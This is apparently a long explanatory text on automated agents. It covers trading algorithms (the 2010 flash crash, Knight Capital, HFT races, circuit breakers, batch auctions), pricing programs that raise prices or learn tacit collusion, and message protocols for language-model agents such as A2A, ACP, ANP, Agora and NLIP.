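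Kirilenko and colleagues examined the fast traders' role using records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out the 16 that traded most often while holding few contracts. These accounts made up 34% of the volume over the previous three days. The researchers found no significant change in how the accounts' holdings responded to price from second to second while the market fell. Together, the 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed the sale.

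The fast traders may still have made the crash worse. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further. A program that always sells soon after buying does little harm when other buyers are waiting, but on 6 May hardly any were left.

In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them. He pleaded guilty in 2016. He had placed large E-mini sell orders on the day of the crash, which could have made other traders more reluctant to buy, but he had used the same method on many other days without causing a crash.

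### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because it installed new software incorrectly. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the mistake. Knight had written new code for its order router, a program that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

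The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

When the market opened, orders with that switch set reached the eighth server, which sent out smaller orders without stopping. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares it would have to buy back.

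Every one of these orders would have passed a signature check, because they came from Knight. The router needed to compare the total it had sent with what customers had ordered. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not send this information to the router.

Knight's staff had several chances to stop the losses. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 emails containing a reference to the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit. That limit was not connected to the router, so exceeding it did not block any orders.

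Staff then tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

A rule that the SEC had adopted in 2010 already required brokers to automatically block orders that exceeded preset financial limits. The SEC found that Knight lacked such a block, and that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event. It also found that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff could have shut off the router long before anyone understood the fault, and each minute of delay cost about $10 million on average.

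### Why being first pays

Trading firms spend heavily on speed because exchanges handle messages one at a time. Budish, Cramton and Shim explain the incentive in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). Suppose ten equally fast firms trade a share, one of them quotes prices, and all ten see the same news at the same moment. The quoting firm sends a message to cancel its outdated quote, while the other nine send orders to trade against it, which is called sniping. The exchange is equally likely to process any of the ten messages first, so the quoting firm cancels in time only one time in ten.

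Let L be the daily loss from sniping if the quoting firm never cancelled in time, and let R be what it earns from ordinary investors through the spread. With N firms, the daily profits before the cost of equipment are:

Quoting firm: R − L(N − 1)/N

Each sniper: L/N

Any firm can choose either role, so in equilibrium the two profits are equal, which gives R = L. The spread therefore has to be wide enough to cover the entire loss from sniping. More firms join until the profit L/N just pays for the fast equipment each one needs, and together the firms then spend L on speed. If L is $10,000 a day and there are ten firms, each earns $1,000 and spends it on equipment, and investors pay the $10,000 through the spread. Making every firm twice as fast would not change this result. (L itself falls as the spread widens, because a small price change then no longer makes a quote worth sniping.)

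Budish and colleagues tested the idea on the E-mini and an exchange-traded fund that follows the same index. The two prices should move together, but one often moves slightly earlier, so a fast firm can profit by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. According to the Richmond Fed's *Research Spotlight* summary of their results, the median opportunity lasted 97 ms in 2005 and 7 ms in 2011, while the profit from each stayed about the same. Firms therefore had to keep getting faster to make the same money. In 2010 Spread Networks opened a cable between Chicago and the New York area that cost about $300 million and cut the round trip from 16 ms to 13 ms.

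The account records from May 2010 fit this explanation too. In the three days before the crash, the 16 fastest accounts placed 34% of the buy orders that traded immediately against waiting offers. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these accounts' share was 58% among the last 100 contracts traded before a price rise and 15% just after it.

Ordinary trading records do not show the races because they leave out losing attempts. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained every message sent to the London Stock Exchange over about two months in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. For a typical large share, they found about one race a minute. The most common length was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), and races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of wins and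 losses. The average race was worth only about half of the smallest price step, but they estimated the total at some $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

There is also good evidence that computerised trading has made markets cheaper to use. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld studied a change in 2003, when the New York Stock Exchange automated its price quotes for one group of shares after another. Algorithmic trading then increased, and spreads on large companies' shares narrowed. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) describes a similar division among theoretical models. In some models, fast traders quote better prices because they can update them quickly, while in others the spending on speed is wasteful.

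Computers can lower the cost of trading even while sniping keeps it higher than it needs to be. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending sniping would cut the cost of trading by a further 17%. Narrow spreads on ordinary days are also little guide to what happens in a crash. E-mini traders had no obligation to keep quoting prices when the market fell.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker automatically halts or slows trading when a measured quantity, usually a price change, passes a threshold. US exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. On 6 May 2010 the market's fall stayed just short of the first threshold, then 10%, so it did not trigger a market-wide halt. Under the rules in force since 2013, exchanges compare the S&P 500 with its previous close. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7% stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another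 15. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

Individual shares have a separate brake, called limit up-limit down. It sets a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% either way for most large companies during most of the day, so a share that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $38 and stays there for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes, then reopens it with an auction. A mistaken order therefore cannot trade at one cent, and a brief shortage of buyers often ends before a full halt is necessary.

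These bands worked badly on 24 August 2015. The S&P 500 fell about 5% soon after the opening, too little for a market-wide halt, but SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. Many were in exchange-traded funds, which own a collection of shares and trade like a single share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning some of the holdings had not started trading or were halted, so traders could not tell what the funds were worth and stayed away. The funds then fell much further than their holdings, which set off more halts. Because the bands also limited upward moves, a fund that was recovering quickly could be halted again.

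A publicly known threshold can also make people sell earlier. A trader who expects a halt at 7% may sell when the market is down 6%, for fear of being unable to sell later, which brings the halt closer. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modelled this "magnet effect" in 1994. China seemed to experience it in January 2016, under new rules that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market at 7%. After the first halt on 7 January, the market fell to the 7% limit within a minute or two, and the regulator suspended the rules that night.

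The US market-wide breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, each time after the index fell 7%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reported in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market and found no significant rush to sell as the index approached the threshold. One likely reason for the difference from China is the distance to the threshold that ended trading for the day. After the first halt, that threshold was 2 percentage points away in China and 13 in the US.

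### The speed bump

The trading venue IEX, which opened in 2013 and became a full US exchange in 2016, delays messages by 350 microseconds. It sends them through a coil of about 61 km of optical fibre between its members and its matching computer. The delay mainly protects orders whose price IEX adjusts automatically.

Suppose a pension fund places an order on IEX to buy at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices on all exchanges. These are $10.00 and $10.02, so the fund would pay $10.01. Prices elsewhere then fall to $9.98 and $10.00. A fast trader notices and sends IEX an order to sell to the fund at $10.01. While that order is in the coil, IEX receives the new prices by a route that bypasses the coil and lowers the fund's bid to $9.99, which saves the fund two cents a share.

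The coil does not help a firm that quotes a fixed price, because it delays the firm's cancellation and the snipers' orders by the same 350 microseconds, so they arrive in the same order as before. To protect such quotes, an exchange has to delay only the orders that would trade against them. The Canadian exchange Alpha began doing this in 2015, with a delay of 1 to 3 ms. The objection is that market makers can then offer attractive prices and withdraw them when they see a large order arriving elsewhere. In 2020 the SEC rejected a similar 4 ms delay proposed by the exchange operator Cboe.

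### The batch auction

Budish and colleagues proposed batch auctions to remove the reward for small differences in speed. In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a fixed interval and then clears them together at one price. Budish's slides, *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, give intervals of 100 ms or 10 ms as examples.

Suppose a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at $10.00 when news raises their value to $10.10. Trader A's order to buy them reaches the exchange 40 ms into an interval, and trader B's arrives at 41 ms. In a continuous market, A buys all the shares at $10.00 and gains $100. B gets nothing, even if it was willing to pay more, so it has a reason to spend money on becoming 1 ms faster.

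In a batch auction with an interval of 100 ms, the market maker has another 59 ms after B's order to cancel its offer. If it cancels, neither trader gets the old price; otherwise, A and B have to compete on price. Say A bids $10.06 and B bids $10.09, each for all 1,000 shares. When the interval ends, the exchange looks for a price at which demand equals supply. At $10.06 or less, the two traders together want 2,000 shares. Above $10.06 and up to $10.09, only B wants to buy, and its 1,000 shares match the offer. B gets the shares although its order came later. If the exchange uses the midpoint of that range, B pays $10.075 a share, and the market maker gets $75 more than it would have at its outdated quote.

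A's lead of 1 ms now matters only if an interval ends between the two orders. With intervals of 100 ms, the chance of that is one in a hundred, falling to one in ten thousand for a lead of 10 microseconds.

Batch auctions have been tested less than circuit breakers. Taiwan's stock exchange long cleared orders in batches, most recently every five seconds, but switched to continuous trading in March 2020. In Europe, Cboe has run auctions lasting up to 100 ms since 2015, alongside continuous markets in the same shares. Traders can still snipe outdated quotes on the continuous exchanges, so these auctions do not show what would happen if the whole market switched to batches.

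In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues predicted from their model that batching should make small flash crashes less likely, since market makers with less fear of sniping would offer to trade larger quantities. Batching would not have stopped Knight's router. With an interval of 100 ms, an exchange clears 27,000 auctions in 45 minutes, and the router could have sent new orders to every one.

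## Pricing programs that raise prices without exchanging messages, 2011 to 2024

In April 2011, two booksellers' programs raised the Amazon price of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on how fruit flies develop, to more than $23 million. Used copies cost from $35.54, but the booksellers, profnath and bordeebook, each offered a new copy for over a million dollars. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes how he followed the prices daily until he could work out the rules behind them.

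Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Starting from profnath's price on the day Eisen's laboratory found the listing, the two rules give:

| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,730,046 | $2,198,177 |
| 2 | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 |
| 3 | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 |

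The last figure is within two dollars of the price Eisen saw. Each round multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so the price doubles roughly every three days. At that rate, a book priced at $135 takes about 51 days to reach $23.7 million. If the product of the two multipliers had been below 1, the price would have fallen towards zero.

The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97. Eisen guessed that profnath wanted its copy to be slightly cheaper than the only other new one, and that bordeebook did not own the book and would have had to buy it from profnath to fill an order. Each rule makes sense by itself, but neither program had an upper limit on its price.

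The programs exchanged no messages and only read each other's public prices. They earned their owners nothing, because nobody would pay millions for the book. Sellers profit from a high price only if customers still buy and no rival wins them over with a lower price.

### Why quick repricing can hold prices up

Suppose n sellers supply the same good at the same cost, and customers buy from whichever is cheapest. If all charge the monopoly price, which maximizes their total profit, that total is Π per period and each seller gets Π/n. A seller that charges one cent less gets almost all of Π, but only until the others react. Suppose they react by pricing at cost from then on, which leaves every seller with no profit. This threat is credible in the sense used for Rubinstein's bargaining, because a seller can't gain by changing its own price while all the others price at cost.

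With d again as the discount factor, here for a delay of one period, keeping the high price is worth Π/n now, dΠ/n from the next period, and so on, which adds up to Π/(n(1 − d)). Undercutting is worth Π once. The high price therefore holds if

Π/(n(1 − d)) ≥ Π, and hence d ≥ 1 − 1/n

To sustain a high price, two sellers need a discount factor, d, of at least 0.5, and 20 sellers need 0.95. With interest of 10% a year, compounded continuously, a period of t years gives d = e^(−0.1t). The 20 sellers can therefore sustain the high price if they can change their prices every month (d = 0.992), but not if they can change them only once a year (d = 0.905). The longest period that works is about six months. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, make the same argument about pricing software: the faster rivals react, the less time a seller has to profit from undercutting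 them.

The formula gives less reason to worry about computers than it first seems to. The map publisher's four suppliers need a discount factor of only 0.75, which they would have even if they changed their prices every two years. With hourly changes, the condition for keeping a monopoly price would hold for more than 87,000 sellers. Markets with thousands of sellers rarely keep such a price, so slow reactions can't be the main obstacle. Sellers also have to settle on the same high price without discussing it and detect when someone undercuts it.

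In 2007 the economists Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz showed that very frequent moves can make collusion impossible when sellers see only noisy signs of their rivals' actions. In their model, two firms decide how much to produce and see only the market price. Because the price also moves for random reasons, a short period gives each firm little information about what the other did.

Suppose a supplier sells an average of 2,500 photographs a day, with a standard deviation of 250, and a rival's secret discount would reduce its sales by 250 a day. If it starts a price war whenever daily sales fall below 2,250, it reacts on half the days with a discount and on 16% of the days without one. If it instead checks sales 25 times a day, average sales per check are 100, with a standard deviation of 50, and the discount lowers them by only 10. A rule that gives a false alarm in 16% of checks then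 detects the discount in only 21% of them. The supplier would start so many needless price wars that keeping the price high would no longer be worthwhile. Waiting for the whole day's figures doesn't help in the model, because the rival sees the same figures and can cheat once they already look good.

This result matters most where deals are private. A supplier that sends the publisher a confidential quote learns only whether it won the order. But online shops post their prices, and Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) note in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that sellers on Amazon can look up any product's current and past prices with a simple query. In such markets sellers can see at once when a rival undercuts them, and the remaining question is whether programs can find a common high price by themselves.

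### Programs that learned to collude

Calvano and colleagues tested this with simulated sellers that used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action earns the most in each situation. In the main version, two sellers offered similar products and chose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly price. The competitive level is what each seller would charge if it maximized its profit given the other's price and ignored later reactions. Each situation was defined by the two prices in the previous period, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 situations. Each program therefore kept a table with 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells, one for each price it could choose in each situation.

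A cell holds an estimate of the profit, now and later, from choosing that price. After each period the program updates the one cell it has just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + d × best value in the new situation)

The learning rate α determines how much a single result counts. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, α was 0.15 and d was 0.95. If the old value is 6.00, the period's profit is 0.30 and the best value in the new situation is 6.10, the new value is about 6.01. The program usually chooses the price with the highest value but sometimes picks one at random to gather experience. It makes these random choices less often over time.

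The programs started without any knowledge of the market or any instruction to cooperate, and they could not communicate. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and measured the result as a profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means full competition and a gain of 100% means a perfect cartel. The gain was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of experimentation. In the main setting, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. Early laboratory experiments with people often found tacit collusion in pairs but almost never in groups of four, though some later experiments found more.

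Economists call high prices collusive when sellers keep them up by rewarding cooperation and punishing undercutting. High prices alone do not prove collusion, because a program might have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues tested for collusion by forcing one program to cut its price for a single period after learning had finished. In sessions where both programs had been charging 1.78, the other program reduced its price to about 1.54 in the next period. Both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable for the program that made it in more than 95% of cases and lowered its discounted profits by 3–4% on average.

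If the forced cut was small, both programs cut their prices even further in the next period before raising them again, which would not happen if prices were just drifting back to their resting point. Without memory of past prices, which punishment requires, the programs earned profits close to the competitive level. A low discount factor of 0.35 reduced the profit gain to 16%, and the coarse list of prices could account for about 12 points of that. These tests are strong evidence that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, at least in this simulated market.

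### How long the learning takes

The main objection is that the programs needed far too long to learn. Calvano and colleagues counted learning as complete when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. Reaching that point took between about 400,000 and several million periods, with an average of 850,000 in the middle of the range they tested. That average equals about eight years if sellers change prices every five minutes, and more than 2,300 years if they change them daily.

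The early periods would also be expensive for a real shop. In the main setting, the chance of a random price after t periods is e^(−0.000004t), so the program still picks two thirds of its prices at random after 100,000 periods. A shop that changed its price every five minutes would take nearly a year to reach that point, charging mostly random prices throughout.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before learning is complete, although only modestly at first, and that firms could train their programs in a simulation before using them. To test whether such training would carry over, they paired trained programs with new partners. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a program had learned worked only with its old partner. The programs then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time, which could still mean up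 to about ten months if the original learning took eight years.

They also point out that Q-learning is slow by design, since it updates one cell at a time and ignores the fact that neighbouring prices have similar effects. Faster methods exist, and financial markets can fit millions of periods into days or hours. Neither point shows that faster programs would collude as well, or that the result carries over to financial markets, where supply and demand work differently. The study gives good reason to think tacit collusion between programs is possible, but little idea of how often shops' software achieves it. (Language-model agents, which researchers began to test as sellers in 2024, need no such training period.)

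### A faster rival and no collusion

Prices can also rise when no seller punishes anyone. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied online shops that change their prices at different speeds, using hourly prices of allergy medicines from five large US retailers between April 2018 and October 2019. Two retailers could change a price within an hour, one changed prices once a day in the early morning, and two changed them once a week, just after midnight on Sunday. The figures here come from the October 2021 version of the paper, and a journal published it in 2023.

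The fast retailers reacted to the slow ones. When a weekly retailer changed the price of a product, the two fastest retailers made 13% and 34% more price changes to the same product over the next three days than they otherwise would have. The fast retailers also charged less. Compared with the fastest retailer, the daily retailer charged about 10% more for identical products and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

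To see why unequal speed raises prices, suppose two suppliers sell copies of similar photographs, and an extra copy costs them nothing. If one charges p euros and its rival charges r, it sells 42 − 3p + 2r copies a day, so it earns the most by charging 7 + r/3 euros. If both set prices simultaneously, each charges 10.50 euros and earns 330.75 euros a day.

Now let supplier A fix its price for a week while supplier B can change its price every few minutes. B will answer any price of A's with its own best reply, and A knows this. If A charges less, B will charge less too, so A gains few customers from the cut. A therefore does best to charge 12 euros, and B replies with 11:

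| | A's price | B's price | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed | €10.50 | €10.50 | €330.75 | €330.75 |
| B much faster | €12.00 | €11.00 | €336.00 | €363.00 |

Both suppliers earn more and their customers pay more, though B only does what is best for it at each moment. In a letter to the UK's competition authority, MacKay and Brown say the slower sellers give up on price competition because the faster one has outmanoeuvred them. Rules against price-fixing agreements don't cover this, since there is no agreement.

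In this example, prices rise because the sellers differ in speed, not because of speed itself. If A also bought fast software and both sellers chose their best price at each moment, prices would return to 10.50 euros. Brown and MacKay found that prices can be sustained up to the monopoly level if both sellers instead commit for a time to formulas based on each other's prices, as the two booksellers did. This is possible even if the formulas contain no punishment for undercutting. For example, if a seller's program reliably matches every price cut, its rival has little reason to make one.

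Brown and MacKay fitted their model to the five retailers' prices and market shares. They estimated that the unequal technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, compared with a market in which all five set prices at the same time. The estimate depends on the model correctly describing how customers choose between shops. The price differences may also have other causes. Brown and MacKay found that differences in shipping and distribution costs explained little, but accept that the slower retailers may have customers who care less about price.

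### Petrol stations in Germany

The best real-market evidence on what happens when sellers adopt pricing software comes from German petrol stations, which must report their prices to a public database. Software that sets prices automatically became widely available to them in 2017, and Harrington (2024) names a2i Systems as a supplier with many German users. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how the software affected stations' margins, the difference between the price of petrol and its cost to the station.

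The four researchers did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred it from how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each of these four measures, they looked for the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, report that about 20% of stations met this test, and that most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were advertising the software.

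Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead because a station might, for example, buy the software after a new competitor had reduced its margins. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software in place of each station's own decision. A brand's head office may help its stations pay for new technology, and its decision is less likely to depend on what happens at one station. This method works only if the brand did not make other changes at the same time that raised margins.

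The size of the effect differs between versions of the study. In the 2020 working paper, Assad and co-authors found that adoption raised margins by 9%, and only for stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted and did not change if only one did. Clark and Ershov, summarising the 2023 version, give about 15% for adopters overall and almost 40% for markets of two or three stations in which all had adopted. MSI's (2024) notice for a talk Ershov gave in July of that year gives 30% instead of almost 40%. In the version published in 2024, margins again rose only for stations with competitors, and in markets of two or three stations only if all of them adopted.

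These are percentages of the margin, so the percentage increase in the pump price is much smaller. If a station's margin is 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase adds about 2.2 cents to the price.

The comparison with monopoly stations is the most informative part of the design because, if the software raised margins by predicting demand better, those stations should have gained too. A difference in speed is also unlikely to explain the result for a single adopter, since Brown and MacKay's model predicts higher prices when only one of two sellers becomes faster. Tacit collusion fits the pattern better, but Brown and MacKay note that the pattern would also fit two sellers that had each committed to a pricing formula.

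In markets where all stations had adopted pricing programs, a station became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to answer an increase. This looks like punishment or price matching. A faster response to competitors was one of the four signs used to identify adopters, which may explain some of the result but does not as easily explain the difference between cuts and increases.

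Mistakes in identifying adopters could bias the estimates in either direction. If the test picked out some non-users by chance, the software's effect would look smaller than it was. If it picked out stations that had changed their whole pricing policy, perhaps under a new manager, the estimate would include the effect of that policy. Clark and Ershov also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by the software firms or petrol brands.

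The data also don't show whether competing stations used the same software. If they did, a supplier might have used information from one station to set prices at another. Programs from different suppliers would have had to reach the higher price by reacting to each other. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the software in use, which would help separate the two explanations and record which stations had adopted the software, so that researchers don't have to guess.

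## Message protocols for language-model agents, 2023 to 2026

An agent that hands work to another agent has to explain what it wants, and until about 2023 this usually required a formal vocabulary. Under FIPA-ACL, two agents could discuss aerial photographs only if their programmers had built in the same terms. A language model can read a request in ordinary English and can usually tell that "aerial photo" and "picture taken from a plane" mean the same thing.

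Language models can also operate other software when given a description of it. In *A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Ehtesham, Singh and colleagues (2025) trace this to function calling, which OpenAI introduced in 2023. A developer gives the model a list of functions with a description of each. The model chooses a function and writes its name and input values in JSON, a plain-text data format. An ordinary program then runs the function.

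This flexibility makes some errors harder to notice. A FIPA agent replied "not-understood" to a message containing an unknown word, whereas a language model nearly always produces some interpretation. If the map publisher asks for photographs "by next Friday" and the supplier's model picks the wrong Friday, neither agent reports an error. Sander and colleagues also warn that small changes in a prompt's wording can produce entirely different outputs.

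### From frameworks to protocols

Developers first connected language-model agents inside single programs, using frameworks with ready-made message patterns. In CAMEL, a research framework from 2023, one agent gives instructions and another carries them out. Microsoft's AutoGen, from the same year, can put several agents in a group chat where a manager picks the next speaker. CrewAI assigns roles to agents and passes subtasks between them.

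These patterns work because one developer controls all the agents. The publisher cannot load its suppliers' agents into its own program, and the suppliers would be unlikely to share them. Ehtesham and colleagues criticise the frameworks for using their own communication layers and fixed lists of tools, so that agents built with different frameworks can't easily work together. Connecting every pair of ten platforms would take 45 custom links, but with a common protocol each platform needs only one implementation. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), the aim of common protocols is to save businesses this custom work.

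Companies began to publish message protocols for language-model agents in late 2024. Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, in November 2024. For communication between agents, IBM launched the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) in March 2025, and Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A) a month later. Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host for shared software projects, in June 2025, and ACP merged into A2A that August.

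*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) dates the final text of version 1.0 to 12 March 2026. On 17 August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a part of the Linux Foundation that also hosts MCP. AAIF's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back A2A and that companies use it in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. AAIF has an interest in promoting its project, and the number of backers doesn't show how often agents from different companies exchange messages.

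### One task in A2A

The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* assumes that each agent is opaque to the others. The publisher's agent sees only what the supplier's agent publishes and sends, not its model, tools or plans.

The exchange begins with an Agent Card, a file that the supplier keeps at a fixed place on its web domain. The card lists the name and skills of the supplier's agent, its connection methods in order of preference, the kinds of login it accepts, and whether it can send updates while it works. The publisher's agent reads the card and picks the first connection method it supports.

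Next, the publisher's agent needs credentials, such as an access token. A2A leaves obtaining them to other systems, so an agent can find a new supplier automatically and still have to wait for someone to open an account. The agent then includes the credentials in every request, over an encrypted connection.

The request itself can use JSON-RPC, a convention for calling a named function on another computer. Shortened, a request for the photographs looks like this:

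```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "SendMessage",
  "params": {
    "message": {
      "messageId": "order17-1",
      "role": "ROLE_USER",
      "parts": [{
        "text": "Please quote for 20 aerial photographs of
                 the town centre, for less than 500 euros."
      }]
    }
  }
}
```

The method field names the function, and the role field shows that the message comes from the client, the side that asks for work. The parts field holds the content, which can be text, a file, a link or structured data. The FIPA message for the same request had separate fields for the type of act, the vocabulary and the deadline for replies. An A2A client can write all of this in the text of the request.

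The supplier's agent can answer a simple question with a single message. For longer work it creates a task with its own identifier and reports which state the task is in:

| Kind of state | States | What the publisher's agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Active | submitted, working | wait, follow updates or ask to cancel |
| Interrupted | input required, authorisation required | supply what is missing, or ask to cancel |
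| Final | completed, failed, cancelled, rejected | read the result or start a new task |

A ninth value means that the state is unknown. By default, the call returns only when the task reaches an interrupted or final state. This works when the answer takes five seconds, but when an agent's call times out during a long job, Ghumare suspects that this default is the cause. The specification is inconsistent on this point, because another passage requires the call to return immediately.

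If the client instead asks for an immediate return, it can follow the task in three ways. It can poll, asking for the task's state at regular intervals. For a 20-minute job, polling every five seconds takes 240 requests, and the client still learns of the result 2.5 seconds late on average. It can keep a connection open and receive a stream of updates. Or it can register a web address to which the supplier's agent sends notifications. The same notification may arrive twice, so the client has to recognise duplicates.

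Suppose the supplier has both summer and winter photographs. Its agent changes the task's state to "input required" and asks which ones the publisher wants. The publisher's agent replies with a message that includes the task's identifier, and the work continues. The supplier's agent then sends the photographs as an artifact, A2A's term for a task's output, and changes the state to "completed". After that, the task accepts no more messages.

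The publisher's agent can ask to cancel at any time before that, but the supplier's agent may be unable to comply, for example because the survey aircraft has already taken off. The supplier's agent reports through A2A whether the cancellation succeeded, but the protocol doesn't determine whether the publisher owes anything for the flight. FIPA's Contract Net standard had the same gap.

### Other ways to design the messages

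ACP used REST, the ordinary conventions of web services, so developers could call an agent without a special software library. A message could contain several parts, each labelled with its type, and the caller could wait for the answer or collect it later. An agent's description could also be packaged with its software, so others could find the agent even when it was not running. After ACP merged with A2A, companies no longer had to choose between the two, and A2A now offers a REST version as well.

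The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) focuses more on interactions between agents that don't already know each other. It uses decentralised identifiers, a W3C standard that lets an agent prove with a private key that it controls an identifier, without asking a central registry. Agents then find each other and communicate directly over encrypted connections. ANP also describes agents in JSON-LD, a data format that links terms to published definitions, so it keeps some of the shared vocabulary that language models were expected to make unnecessary. Ehtesham and colleagues recommend adopting protocols gradually, ending with ANP for open marketplaces. Sander and colleagues classified nine protocols and found that decentralised discovery was still rare.

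In Agora, a research protocol from 2024, two agents begin by communicating in natural language. If they expect to exchange the same kind of message often, they can agree on a more efficient routine for it and write it down. For example, the routine for a price request might specify a place, a number of photographs and a maximum price, in that order. Each side then uses a program, which a model can write, to handle these messages. Later messages refer to the routine by its hash, a short code computed from its text. Changing even one character gives a different hash, so both agents can check that they have the same text.

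Suppose handling a request with language models costs 4 cents, running the agreed program costs almost nothing, and agreeing on the routine and writing the programs costs 2 euros. The routine pays for itself after 50 requests, but for a single purchase, plain language is cheaper. Sander and colleagues report that Agora's designers see a conflict among three aims: handling many kinds of message, keeping computing and network costs low, and being easy for any agent to adopt. Agora tries to ease this conflict by using different kinds of message for frequent and rare exchanges, but its agents must be able to write and run new code.

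The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) standardises the message envelope and leaves most of the content to the agents. The standards body Ecma International published the first edition, *Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)*, in December 2025. The envelope can hold text, structured data, files and locations, and companion standards define how to send it over three common kinds of connection. The AI Alliance (2025) lists IBM, Red Hat, Cisco and ServiceNow among the companies involved, and contrasts the open project with agent software that one company controls. People can also use the protocol to talk to agents, so one client program could in principle work with any company's NLIP agent.

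These designs differ most in how much the agents must agree on before their first exchange. With NLIP, they need to agree on little more than the message envelope. A2A adds a common set of task states, which lets an ordinary program follow a job without reading the text. With Agora, two agents can make later messages as precise as they choose, but only after agreeing on a routine.

### What the receiver can check

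Of these protocols, A2A does the most to verify the identity of the other agent. The supplier's agent must check the publisher's credentials on every request, and the publisher's agent should check the certificate of the supplier's web domain. The supplier can also sign its Agent Card, though A2A does not require this. The signing program first puts the card into a standard form, with fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, so that signatures can be compared.

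A valid signature does not prove that a card came from the supplier, because the card itself can link to the key used to check it. An impostor could sign a false card with its own key and link to that key. The publisher's agent therefore needs other evidence that the key belongs to the supplier, such as a list of trusted keys. Similarly, ANP's identifiers can show that the publisher is dealing with the same key holder as last month, but not that this key holder owns an aircraft.

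Encryption prevents outsiders from altering a message only while it is in transit. The A2A specification defines a signature for Agent Cards but not for ordinary messages or artifacts. If the supplier's agent offers 20 photographs for 450 euros and the supplier later denies it, the publisher has only its own log of the conversation. The task's history may not help either, since the supplier's agent decides which messages to keep in it. The specification warns clients not to rely on messages for critical information.

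The protocols do less to establish an agent's authority than its identity. Each agent sets its own rules for what a logged-in client may do. A token that lets the publisher's agent open tasks with a supplier shows that the agent may use the service, but not that the publisher has authorized it to spend 450 euros.

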